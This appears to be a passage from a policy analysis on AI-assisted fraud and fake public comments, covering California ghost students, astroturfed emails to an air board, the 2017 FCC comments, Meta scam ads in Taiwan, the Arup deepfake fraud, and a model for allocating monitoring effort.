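Almost anyone can enrol at a Californian community college or email a regional air-quality board. Fraudsters have enrolled fake students at the colleges to collect financial aid. In 2025 a lobbying campaign sent one such board more than 20,000 emails, and some of the supposed senders later denied writing them. Neither body could reliably check identities, so both cases seem to support the claim that deception does the most damage where monitoring is thin. But both bodies also had to accept students or emails with little proof of identity, which would invite fakes even at a rich institution.

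### Why fake students are profitable

California has 116 community colleges with 2.2 million students. They are open to everyone in the state with a high school diploma or equivalent, according to the California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges Reserve Funds* (2026). A fake applicant therefore needs no grades, references or interview. The fraud usually goes like this:

1. The fraudster applies through CCCApply, the statewide portal, under an invented or stolen identity. Applying is free.
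2. The fake student enrols in online classes, preferably ones with no live sessions, so no teacher ever sees a face.
3. The fraudster applies for federal and state aid under the same identity.
4. The college pays out the aid early in the term. Many low-income students in California pay no tuition, so most of the grant arrives as cash for living costs.
5. The fake student disappears, or stays enrolled to collect the next payment.

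None of this requires AI. The US Department of Education's inspector general described much the same scheme in 2011. Fraud rings chose colleges with low fees and online classes, because the college paid the student whatever was left of the grant after fees. The inspector general had opened about 100 investigations by then.

The pandemic made the scheme much easier because most of California's community colleges moved nearly all their classes online, according to the California Legislature's *Fraudulent Student Audit Request*. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, the colleges' central administration, the Chancellor's Office, suspected that about 20% of applicants were fake. The figure reached 34% in spring 2025, according to CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026). If the number of real applicants had stayed the same, fake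 applications would have roughly doubled, from 25 to 52 for every 100 real ones. AI could account for at most about that increase, and some of it probably comes from better detection.

AI may matter more after enrolment. *Fraud Prevention*, from the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office, lists teachers' checks on whether a student is attending class as one of the office's defences. To pass such a check, a fraudster with 50 fake students once had to write 50 sets of assignments, which a chatbot can now write in an afternoon. Burke and Willis (2026), in *Inside California community colleges' persistent struggle to stamp out financial aid fraud*, describe scammers who complete a whole term to look legitimate, then steal aid in the next.

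Identity checks can fail too. In San Diego, a suspicious applicant appeared on Zoom with a valid-looking ID that matched the applicant's face. Staff grew doubtful only because the person's internet address jumped from Nairobi to Virginia. Victor DeVore, the district's dean of student services, told CalMatters that AI and tools for hiding a user's location had made fraud harder to detect. Either a deepfake or a good forged card could explain the matching face.

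### Suspected, enrolled and paid

The most alarming figures are for applications, and very few fake applications lead to a payment. The Associated Press obtained fraud reports for 2024 through a public records request and analysed them in a story carried by Fortune (2025).

| Stage, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Applications reported as fraudulent | 1.2 million |
| Suspected fake enrolments | 223,000 |
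| Aid stolen and not recovered | at least $11.1 million |

About one fraudulent application in five led to a suspected fake enrolment. The number of fake enrolees who received money is missing, but if each took $3,000, there were about 3,700, equal to 0.3% of the fraudulent applications. The fraud persisted despite this low estimated success rate because attempts cost almost nothing.

The Chancellor's Office gave a more reassuring account, saying that colleges blocked the 31% of 2024 applications that were fraudulent and that only a tiny fraction of fake students got through, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025). That is a fair description of payments but not of enrolments, because a fake student who is never paid still takes a seat that a real student may need to graduate. In ABC7 News' *'Ghost students' stealing millions in financial aid from CA community colleges*,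 the chancellor of one district described classes in which perhaps six of the enrolled students were real.

Fraudsters took an average of about $9 per attempt ($11.1 million across 1.2 million applications). In 2025 the colleges' governing board voted to explore an application fee of up to $10. A $10 fee would have cost fraudsters more than they took on average. It might have stopped people who send thousands of applications, though not a careful fraudster whose fake applications usually get paid. It would also have charged every real applicant for a problem that fraudsters caused. The Chancellor's Office dropped the idea once fraud declined.

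The losses are small relative to total aid. CalMatters (2025) reported that in 12 months colleges gave fake students more than $10 million in federal aid and $3 million in state aid, or 0.4% of the roughly $3.2 billion total. Federal losses had more than doubled in a year, according to CalMatters' *Fake student aid*, but a finance executive at the Chancellor's Office thought colleges had become better at detecting fraud, which would make the increase look larger than it was.

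These figures cover only the fraud that colleges noticed, so recording bias is a serious problem. *"Ghost Students" Still Collecting Fraudulent Aid* (2025), from the campaign group OpenTheBooks, argues that the true cost in California is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, based on what one professor sees in her own classes. A loss of $300 million would be more than 9% of all aid to the state's community college students. That is possible, but it needs better evidence, especially if fraudsters favour particular courses.

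### What happened when the checks tightened

Reported losses fell sharply after the peak in early 2025.

| Period | Suspected share of applications statewide | Aid reported lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 20% | no figure |
| 2024 | 31% | at least $11.1 million |
| January to March 2025 | 34% | about $6.5 million |
| Spring 2026 | no figure | about $1.8 million |

The last figure may be too low, because colleges discover some fraud late. In April 2025, the reports showed a little over $3 million in federal aid lost in the first months of that year. A year later, the figure for January to March 2025 had risen to nearly $5.6 million. If the federal losses for spring 2026 grow by the same proportion, from just under $1.5 million to about $2.8 million, they will still be only half the 2025 figure, so I think the fall is real.

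Universal identity checks can't be the main reason for the improvement. The board voted in 2025 to require ID verification for all students from July 2026, but only about half of colleges were doing it by that May, partly because students under 18 were hard to verify. A federal screening process planned for autumn 2025 did not start until April 2026. The timing fits two other changes better. CCCApply improved its filters, and in summer 2025 the Chancellor's Office negotiated a discount on AI software from N2N, which about two-thirds of colleges now use to find suspicious applicants. Comparing losses at those colleges with losses at the others, before and after they adopted the software, would show how much it helped.

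In the Los Rios district, which covers Sacramento, officials suspected fraud in 64% of applications in early 2025 and about 12% in spring 2026. Both figures count only applications that had already passed the state's filter, so the drop could mean fraudsters gave up or that the state now stops their applications earlier.

Estimates of prevented fraud are much less reliable than reported losses. The Department of Education said in April 2026 that its new ID policy had prevented more than $171 million in fraud in California. Jory Hadsell, a technology executive at the Chancellor's Office, replied that the policy had made no difference because most colleges were already complying. N2N's chief executive called the figure baseless and credited his company's software with preventing $34 million. Such estimates can be far too high if they assume that every blocked applicant would otherwise have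 been paid. For example, 57,000 blocked applicants at $3,000 each come to $171 million, even though a later check would have caught nearly all of them.

There is little evidence that the fraud moved to other states. At Normandale Community College in Minnesota, the share of applications that staff considered potentially fraudulent fell from about 42% to 31% (Rasmussen 2026, *Fake website calls out reality of ‘ghost student’ problem at Minnesota colleges*). An influx of fraud from California should have raised that share. But this is only one college, and its checks may have changed.

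The fraudsters who remained in California adapted. Burke and Willis report that scammers were still stealing hundreds of thousands of dollars a month in May 2026. Some claimed to be homeless or under 18, because colleges asked those applicants for less proof, and others used the identities of former students. Ending these exemptions would stop some fraud, but they exist because strict checks would exclude people entitled to enrol, including some of the poorest students.

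In November 2026 the Grossmont-Cuyamaca district near San Diego moved some online classes to in-person teaching because of a suspected fraud ring (O'Connor and McWhinney, 2026, *Enrollment ‘Fraud Ring’ Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction*). In-person teaching makes fraud from Nairobi much harder, but students who work shifts or look after children may have to drop the class. No one knows how many real students the various checks have turned away. The scope of a state audit includes whether the colleges' tools could deny admission to legitimate students and how such students can prove who they are (California State Auditor, *2025-119 California Community Colleges*).

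### The emails to the air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. On 6 June the board rejected them seven to five and sent them back to a committee.

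Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments against the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that public affairs consultant Matt Klink had hired CiviClick to generate them. CiviClick advertises an “AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform”. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California's gas utility. He did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

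The district's staff became suspicious for several reasons. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address, although an advocacy service might relay genuine messages that way too. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the comments and three said they knew nothing about them.

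Three denials show that something went wrong, but they are too few to estimate what share of the other 20,000 comments was false. Even if the five people who replied were typical, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They may well not be typical, because people who find their name on a letter they never wrote have a reason to answer, while others may take an unexpected email from a government office for a scam. If the district had telephoned a random sample until 100 people answered, it could have estimated the share to within about ten percentage points.

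Klink and CiviClick deny that the campaign was fake. In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, Klink said the aim was "real emails from real voters". Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If 20,000 messages came from 500,000 people, about 4% responded, or fewer if some wrote in both rounds of the campaign. That rate is plausible for six months of paid outreach, but it would not excuse the comments whose supposed authors knew nothing about them.

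It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. Clevinger told Takemura that CiviClick had not used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, was highly sceptical of this denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district examined language patterns and technical data in the emails but did not conclude that AI had generated them. The case is therefore better evidence about false identities than about AI.

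### Whether the emails changed the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, a consultant, said in an advertisement that they made “the ultimate difference”, but consultants have a strong incentive to overstate their influence. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a small influence could have mattered.

But the board was also under a lot of other pressure, which could have led a member to vote no without reading any of the emails. Klink said that almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The local US attorney had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people attended the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents worried about the cost.

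The campaign's critics wanted prosecutors to find out who had signed what. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). In the Bay Area, ten people listed as authors said they had sent nothing. The district could email 172 people, but only investigators with legal powers could demand CiviClick's records.

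In response, California passed a law that forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), people may still use AI for their own comments if they send no more than an ordinary person would. The offence covers only fakes made with AI, so if Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI, the law would not have applied to the emails that prompted it, even if every name on them was stolen. The law also lets agencies use AI-detection tools, which are poorly suited to the problem because they would flag a genuine comment dictated to a chatbot but miss a forger who pastes in an ordinary letter.

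### The false comments of 2017

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a much larger body, had already failed in the same way before modern chatbots existed. In 2017 the FCC, which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

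Fake comments to the FCC came from both sides of the net neutrality debate. A campaign funded by the broadband industry paid marketing companies to collect supporters of repealing net neutrality, and the companies mostly copied or invented people's consent. The campaign accounted for about 8.5 million comments. A 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality used simple software to submit another 7.7 million under made-up names. The FCC accepted comments in bulk and did not ask for proof of identity.

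The FCC had about 1,500 employees and a yearly budget of around $350 million. The air district's budget is smaller, at roughly $200 million, but it comes to about $12 a year per resident, compared with $1 for the FCC. Neither spent much of its money on checking who was writing to it.

The fakes probably did less harm at the FCC than at the air board. The FCC's majority had made its position clear before the comments arrived, and said it weighed arguments rather than counting letters. An air board that usually hears from a handful of people is more likely to notice 20,000 comments. Small public bodies may be good targets because few people participate, rather than because monitoring is thin. The FCC case also ended better. State investigators with subpoena powers traced most of the fakes, and three of the marketing companies agreed to pay more than $4 million, though this took almost four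 years.

In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested whether a federal agency would recognise comments written by AI. He used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance, and submitted them to the website of one of the largest agencies in the US government. The site accepted the comments, which made up more than half of all those received. Weiss then told the agency and asked it to withdraw them. People who saw a mixture of real and generated comments did no better than guessing at telling them apart.

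### A small budget or an open door

Selective universities suffer far less from fake students, partly because they have more money but also because of how they admit students. An applicant to Harvard has to pay a fee and arrange for a school to send grades and teachers to write references. Months pass before the university pays any aid, and nearly all undergraduates then live on campus. A fraud ring can't get a thousand fake students through this process, though a determined individual can get through once. Adam Wheeler forged his way into Harvard in 2007 and received about $45,000 in grants and prizes. Despite Harvard's wealth, he went undetected for two years, until a professor spotted plagiarism in his application for a scholarship.

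| Body | Resources | Proof of identity needed to get in | Known fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's community colleges | Modest per student | Little until 2025 | 1.2 million reported applications in 2024 |
| Harvard | Very large | A great deal | Isolated cases |
| South Coast air district | About $200 million a year | None | At least 3 comments, total unknown |
| FCC, 2017 | About $350 million a year | None | Nearly 18 million comments |

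Fakes arrived in bulk where entry was open, whether or not the body was rich. The most useful comparison would be a poor institution with strict entry requirements, but the table has no example of one. The community colleges offer a partial substitute. The district chancellor who spoke to ABC7 News had seen the most fraud in self-paced online classes and less in classes that meet in person. Both types of class share a college and a budget, so the difference must come from how easily someone can take part unseen.

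But openness can't be the whole explanation either. Admission to the community colleges was just as open in spring 2026 as a year earlier, yet reported losses had fallen by about 70%. Better filters reduced the harm because monitoring determines how many of the people who try get paid, while open access mostly affects how many try.

The two explanations also overlap, because the legal power to ask for proof is part of monitoring capacity. Hiring more clerks would not help an agency that is not allowed to ask who is writing. California's open-meeting law requires local bodies to let the public address them on any item of interest. Two civil-liberties groups opposed the 2026 law on AI comments because they thought it created barriers to taking part and did little about fraud, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The air district is considering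 a system to verify that each commenter is human, which would stop bots but not a paid worker typing in other people's names. Planners who spoke to Planning Magazine preferred a light check, such as asking for a postcode, because people may stay silent if asked for more personal data.

Money still matters for checks that people must do by hand. A ten-minute video call with each of the 1.2 million suspected applicants of 2024 would take 200,000 hours, or about 110 full-time employees. At $100,000 each, those employees would cost about as much as the colleges lost that year. Most fake applicants would never turn up, so the real cost would be lower, but a small college might still struggle to staff the calls. Some colleges could afford to spend more. The California State Auditor found in August 2026 that several had growing reserves and no clear plans for using them.

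We don't yet know whether poorer colleges lose more to fraud. CalMatters approached only the five largest districts, so its figures for Los Rios and San Diego can't answer this. The California State Auditor planned to examine one small, one medium and one large college and to look for barriers that keep colleges with fewer resources from dealing with fraud. All three have open admission, so if the small one lost a higher share of its aid, that would suggest a shortage of money or staff was the cause. Three colleges are too few to be sure, but the Chancellor's Office already collects monthly fraud reports from the districts and could make the same comparison across the state.

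## Scam advertising and where fraud losses fall

When California's colleges tightened their checks, there was little sign that the fraud moved to other states. Taiwan's crackdown on scam advertisements is a better test of whether fraud moves elsewhere, because Meta could see where the blocked advertisements went.

### Taiwan's verification rule

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that made social media platforms verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Meta's response did not satisfy the regulators, and in 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers. They also threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement it ran. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Reuters reported these details after reviewing Meta's internal documents, and Carrier Management (2025) republished the report.

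Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam advertisements by 96% and advertisements impersonating someone by 94% over the previous year. Meta's own tests found a much smaller effect, with verification immediately reducing scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it.

The ministry's figures reflect more than verification, because Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platform and opened a portal where citizens could report them. Meta's tests come closer to isolating the effect of verification, but they cover only its immediate effect. Verified advertisers also broke the rules, though only about half as much as unverified ones, so verification alone could not have removed every scam.

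Scams also reach people through private messages. *Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey* (Sung, 2026) reports that 75% of the 2,755 people surveyed in Taiwan in October 2025 had received suspicious messages about investments. Some may have been remembering messages from before the rule, so the survey can't show whether scammers switched from advertisements to private messages.

### Where the blocked advertisements went

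Advertisers on Facebook can target several countries at once. When Taiwan's rule blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta's system showed the same advertisements more often in the advertiser's other target countries. A Meta document from March 2025 noted that “revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries”, and that the harm would move the same way.

Displacement usually takes some effort from the offender. A fraud ring that leaves California's colleges has to learn how another state handles applications and aid. On Facebook, the ad system can shift a scammer's spending to other countries without the scammer doing anything. Suppose an advertiser spends $1,000 a day equally across Taiwan and four other countries, or $200 in each. Once Taiwan blocks the advertiser, the system can spend $250 in each of the other four.

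This is good evidence that displacement happens, but not that it moves harm to thinly monitored places. The advertiser chose the other countries before the block, and they might be the United States and Japan. Reuters reported that Meta recouped much of the lost revenue, but didn't give the exact share or the number of victims in the other countries.

The change would also be too small to show up in those countries' fraud statistics. Before the rule, advertisements that broke Meta's policies on false advertising and banned products brought in about $342 million a year in Taiwan. If 29% of that moved abroad, other countries would account for another $99 million a year. Meta's own analysis suggested that it earned $16 billion a year worldwide from fraudulent advertisements, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s massive China ad fraud problem hurts marketers—and Meta itself*. Revenue from such advertisements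 in the rest of the world would therefore rise by about 0.6%.

Displacement would matter much more if most countries adopted the rule. If markets with 90% of the fraudulent advertising required verification, and 29% of their fraudulent ads moved to markets that did not, fraudulent advertising in the latter would more than triple, from $1.6 billion to about $5.8 billion. That is an upper limit, because some scammers would give up rather than advertise to people with less money.

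### What universal verification would cost

Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking the unverified ones could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. That would be up to $7.9 billion a year, based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The documents indicate that Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. Policy staff planned to announce universal verification in 2025, but Meta's leadership cancelled the plan.

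Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools. He denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He said 70% of its revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified, and that user reports of scams had halved in the past year. In an earlier Reuters story, Horwitz and Tham (2025) quoted him as saying that reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. User reports are a weak measure because they miss the scams that users believe, and they can fall just because people stop reporting.

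Events in Japan give another reason to be careful with such figures. Japanese regulators were checking for scams by searching Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Before long, the staff were finding none for days at a time. Stone pointed out that these deletions also removed the scams from Facebook and Instagram, which is a real benefit. But the searches no longer showed how common scams were under other keywords, a recording bias that Meta helped to create.

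In March 2026 Meta announced that it would verify more advertisers, add AI detection tools and work more closely with police (PPC Land, 2026). It had removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025. Wider verification should leave blocked advertisers with fewer places to advertise. The number of removals can't show whether that has happened, because it rises both when Meta catches a larger share of scams and when there are more scams.

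Checking advertisers where they are based avoids much of the problem, because removing a Chinese advertiser altogether removes its advertisements from every country where they ran. In 2024 about 19% of Meta's revenue from China, or more than $3 billion, came from advertisements for scams and other banned content. The victims included shoppers in Taiwan and investors in the United States and Canada, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). A specialist team at Meta cut the share to 9% in six months, EMARKETER reported, but Meta later disbanded the team.

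### Who loses the money

Recorded losses are the strongest evidence against the share-of-harm version of the claim. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, was the first to count AI-related cases separately. It recorded 22,364 such cases, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion lost to all internet crime.

| Age of person complaining | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Average loss |
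|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or younger | 355 | $0.1 million | $356 |
| 60 or older | 3,143 | $352.5 million | $112,000 |
| Everyone else, including age not given | 18,866 | $540.7 million | $28,700 |

People aged 60 or older accounted for 39% of AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so AI has not obviously changed which age group loses the most. Older people may lose more because some live alone and have nobody to ask about a suspicious call, which would fit the claim that AI harms concentrate where human monitoring is thinnest. They may also lose more because they have more savings than the young, and the complaints don't show how much each explanation contributes.

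Financial loss is also a poor measure of harm to children. People under 20 sent the FBI more than 11,000 reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. They lost only $1.3 million, but most of the harm in those cases isn't financial.

Investment scams made up 71% of the AI-related losses. Only 3% came from frauds in which someone impersonates a company's executives or suppliers to obtain a payment, although the average loss in these frauds was about $224,000.

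The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it contains any reference to AI. The label therefore misses victims who never realised a chatbot was writing to them, and the FBI thinks there are many. It can also include someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" scheme that used no AI.

The FBI's figures by state cover all internet crime, not just AI-related cases. In a comparison of California and Mississippi, losses seem to be higher where people have more money. Californians reported losing $93 per resident and Mississippians $26, a far bigger gap than the difference in their incomes. Californians filed 1.7 times as many complaints per person and lost twice as much per complaint, about $31,600 compared with $15,200. People in Mississippi may report less, but if they reported only the worst cases, their average loss should be higher than California's, not half as large.

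Other countries' records also show large losses in rich, well-monitored places, though their counts cover different things.

| Place | What the 2025 figure covers | Recorded losses | Approximate loss per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Internet crime reported to the FBI, excluding foreign complaints | $19.3 billion | $56 |
| United Kingdom | Payment fraud reported by banks and card companies | £1.28 billion | $25 |
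| Hong Kong | All deception reported to the police | HK$8.1 billion | $140 |

The British total comes from FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026) and the Hong Kong total from the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. Hong Kong's figure may be high partly because its police encourage people to report scams. British banks recorded more than 4 million cases, but there may be fewer victims, because UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts each defrauded card or account separately.

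In Britain, losses from payments that customers didn't authorise fell by 5% in 2025, while losses from transfers that scammers persuaded customers to make rose by 19%. Banks have strong automatic checks against stolen cards, but find it harder to stop a customer who insists on paying. Monitoring may therefore be thinnest for a particular type of payment rather than in a particular place. AI could be making it easier to persuade customers, but the British figures don't count AI-related fraud separately.

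Older people also account for a large share of fraud losses in Hong Kong. In the first quarter of 2026, 1,264 elderly victims lost HK$530 million, 29% of the total, according to The Standard (2026).

Hong Kong's police also count deepfake scams separately. They recorded none among the 11,565 technology crimes reported from January to May 2026, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). That count is probably incomplete. The Record reported that police there had earlier broken up a gang that used deepfakes in romance scams, with victims in Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore. Victims who don't know that the face on a video call was fake will report only a romance scam, so even a well-staffed police force can miss the role of AI.

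### The fraud on Arup

The best-known deepfake fraud hit a large company with plenty of resources. Arup, a British engineering firm, had more than 18,000 staff in 34 offices, according to Fortune (2024). In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office sent fraudsters HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, describes how the fraud worked without naming the firm:

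1. The employee received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, about confidential transactions.
2. The email invited the employee to a group video call. The fraudsters had made the video in advance, using clips and recordings of the officer that they had found online.
3. The fake officer gave instructions on the call, and the fraudsters then found an excuse to end it.
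4. They sent further instructions by instant message, and the employee authorised transfers to five local bank accounts.

Fortune reported that the employee was suspicious at first, but the call overcame those doubts. The employee had made 15 transfers by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

A simple check would probably have exposed the fraud. The video was a recording, so an unexpected question would have gone unanswered, and Arup could also have phoned the real officer. Like *Wired* with its invented freelancer, Arup easily had the capacity to check but did not use it at the right moment.

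Arup's size also helped the fraudsters. Executives of large firms appear in public videos, which fraudsters can use to make fakes. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that copying a voice or video takes very little technical skill. Staff in a company with offices around the world are used to taking instructions from people they rarely meet. In a firm of six people, the employee could have checked the request with the boss in person.

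Hong Kong's police knew of only three deepfake frauds between the start of 2023 and May 2024. In one, a gang used swapped faces to obtain HK$200,000 in loans. In another, a multinational trading company lost nearly HK$4 million after a fake video call. The third was the Arup fraud, which accounted for 98% of the combined losses. When a single case can account for nearly all the losses, the share that falls on well-resourced victims can change completely from year to year.

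### Rich victims and missing records

A fraud on a well-guarded company, like a fake in a national election, can be worth attempting even if it rarely works. If one in a thousand attempts on a company like Arup brings in $25.6 million, the average attempt brings in $25,600, which is more than many small shops have in the bank.

According to *Hong Kong records HK$3.6 billion in cybercrime losses* (Kong, 2025), criminals were getting better at using AI to identify valuable targets, and Hong Kong's losses from technology crime rose by 18% in the first seven months of 2025 even though the number of cases fell. But losses in the first five months of 2026 were 17% lower than a year earlier.

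Most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures fell on individuals, who have no finance department to protect them. A retired investor has money, as Arup does, but lacks Arup's strong defences. The evidence that losses fall on those with money is therefore clearer than the evidence that offenders prefer well-defended targets.

Rich countries also have better ways to get money back, which gives victims a reason to report. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudster's bank account. The FBI had asked for a freeze on the same account a month earlier, after an older person in Missouri complained, so the receiving bank questioned the payment and the city's bank recalled it. The FBI's recovery team helped freeze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake in the cases it took on in 2025.

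A victim in a country without such a service has much less reason to file a complaint. The FBI accepts complaints from anywhere, and in 2025 it received about 180 complaints per million people in Canada, 60 in Britain, 5 in Nigeria and 4 in India. These rates mostly reflect how likely people are to think of reporting to an American police agency.

India's home ministry told parliament that people had reported losing about 228 billion rupees ($2.7 billion) to cyber fraud in 2024. That is about $2 per person, compared with $56 in the United States. But the losses are between 0.06 and 0.07% of national income in both countries, so the burden relative to income may be similar.

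Americans probably lose more dollars per person to fraud than Nigerians do, even counting losses that go unrecorded. If Nigerians lost as much per person, the total would be around $13 billion a year, or roughly 5% of the country's income, which would be hard to overlook. But with unrecorded losses included, Nigerians could easily be losing a larger share of their income than Americans. A $300 loss is an annoyance to many Americans but can be several months' earnings for a Nigerian farmer.

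Loss figures count stolen money where the people robbed live, so they also leave out harm to the people who carry out the scams. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud against Americans and use victims of human trafficking as forced labour. US investigators are pursuing the leaders of compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. The gangs operate there partly because policing is weak, even though the people they rob may live in California.

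### Language as a former defence

Clumsy wording used to give many scams away. Speakers of Finnish, Icelandic, Hungarian and Japanese had extra protection because few foreign scammers could write their languages well. Chatbots now write all four fluently, so fraud in these languages should have increased.

Official statistics provide little evidence on this because police forces and banks generally sort fraud by type and amount, not by the language of the message. None appears to have published a count that isolates the effect of fluent AI text. The FBI warns that chatbots can quickly produce official-sounding emails but gives no figures by language.

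The Council of Anti-Phishing Japan, an industry body, received about 56,000 reports of phishing in 2019, 970,000 in 2022 and 1.7 million in 2024. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so reports had already risen 17-fold before it could have had much effect, and they less than doubled in the next two years. By then, the Japanese language was evidently not much of a barrier to phishing, as machine translation had improved and scammers could copy the text of a bank's real emails.

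Another Japanese series fits the AI explanation better. The National Police Agency recorded about 1,100 unauthorised online bank transfers in 2022 and 5,600 in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. The number then fell to about 4,400 in 2024, although chatbots kept improving. Neither series includes data on whether AI wrote the scam messages.

Gangs can also scam people in their own language without AI, by hiring fluent speakers. In 2023 Cambodia deported 19 Japanese men whom Japanese police suspected of running phone scams from a hotel there. In November 2025 the FBI warned that criminals posing as American health insurers and Chinese police were targeting Chinese speakers in the United States.

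Hiring fluent speakers of a language is only worthwhile for scammers if there are enough potential victims. Suppose a gang must spend $50,000 on fluent staff and expects to steal 5 cents per resident. In Japan, with about 123 million people, it would steal more than $6 million. In Iceland, with about 390,000, it would steal less than $20,000 and lose money. If AI cuts the cost of fluency to $500, Iceland becomes profitable too. AI should therefore make the most difference in small, rich countries, where people have money but hiring speakers of their language used to cost more than scammers could steal.

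Comparing Finland with Ireland and New Zealand could test this. All three are rich and have between five and six million people, but English is the main language only in Ireland and New Zealand. If fluent AI text increases fraud, losses per resident should have grown faster in Finland since 2022 than in the other two. Researchers would need to count losses the same way in all three countries and allow for changes in their banks' checks.

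In some languages, AI's mistakes still help protect people from scams. In 2025, ChatGPT's Greenlandic was so poor that a Greenlander would probably have noticed something wrong with a scam written with it.

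## How safety effort should be divided

An election commission deciding where to assign its next analyst needs to know how much harm the analyst would prevent in each place. Existing records show roughly where harm falls. Most recorded fraud losses fall on people with money, and most recorded political deepfakes show national figures. A commission that went by those records alone would assign the analyst to the national race, even though the analyst might prevent more harm in a place with a small share of the recorded harm.

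### The next unit of effort

Expected harm is attempts ($a$) times success rate ($s$) times damage per success ($d$). If one more unit of monitoring, such as an analyst hired for the length of a campaign, lowers the success rate by $\Delta s$, then

$$\text{harm averted} = a \times \Delta s \times d$$

The figures below are invented.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected harm | Fall in success rate from one more analyst | Harm averted |
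|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National race | 200 | 0.10 | 10 | 200 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Local races | 30 | 0.60 | 4 | 72 | 0.20 | 24 |

The national race accounts for almost three-quarters of the harm, but an extra analyst prevents more harm in the local races, where they may be the only person looking for fakes. Reporters and fact-checkers already follow the national candidates, so another analyst there would mostly find fakes that someone else was about to find.

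The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. With 20 local attempts instead of 30, the local analyst averts only 16 units of harm, less than an analyst assigned to the national race would. The two avert the same amount at 25 local attempts. Real local races may well have fewer than 25, since the British pilot led to only ten referrals.

The second local analyst will also do less than the first. If the second cuts the local success rate by another 0.10, that averts 12 units, so the analyst would again avert more in the national race. With five analysts, the best split would be one local and four national, as long as each national analyst still averted about 20. So the marginal argument can justify sending some help to thinly monitored places without justifying sending half of it or more.

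$\Delta s$ has fewer estimates than any other quantity in this calculation. A commission could estimate it by choosing 40 similar districts, giving an analyst to each of 20 picked at random, and comparing how long fakes stayed uncorrected in the two groups.

### When offenders move

Tighter checks can also cause displacement. If $m$ attempts move to a new target, where each does expected damage $s'd'$, the sum becomes

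$$\text{net harm averted} = a\,\Delta s\,d - m\,\big[s'd' - (s-\Delta s)\,d\big]$$

The bracketed term compares the damage an attempt does after moving to a new target with the damage it would have done at the old target under the tighter checks.

If three of the 30 local attempts move to similar races that no analyst covers, the expected damage from each rises from 1.6 units (0.40 × 4) to 2.4 (0.60 × 4). The local analyst then averts 21.6 units instead of 24. If more than five attempts moved, the national race would be the better choice.

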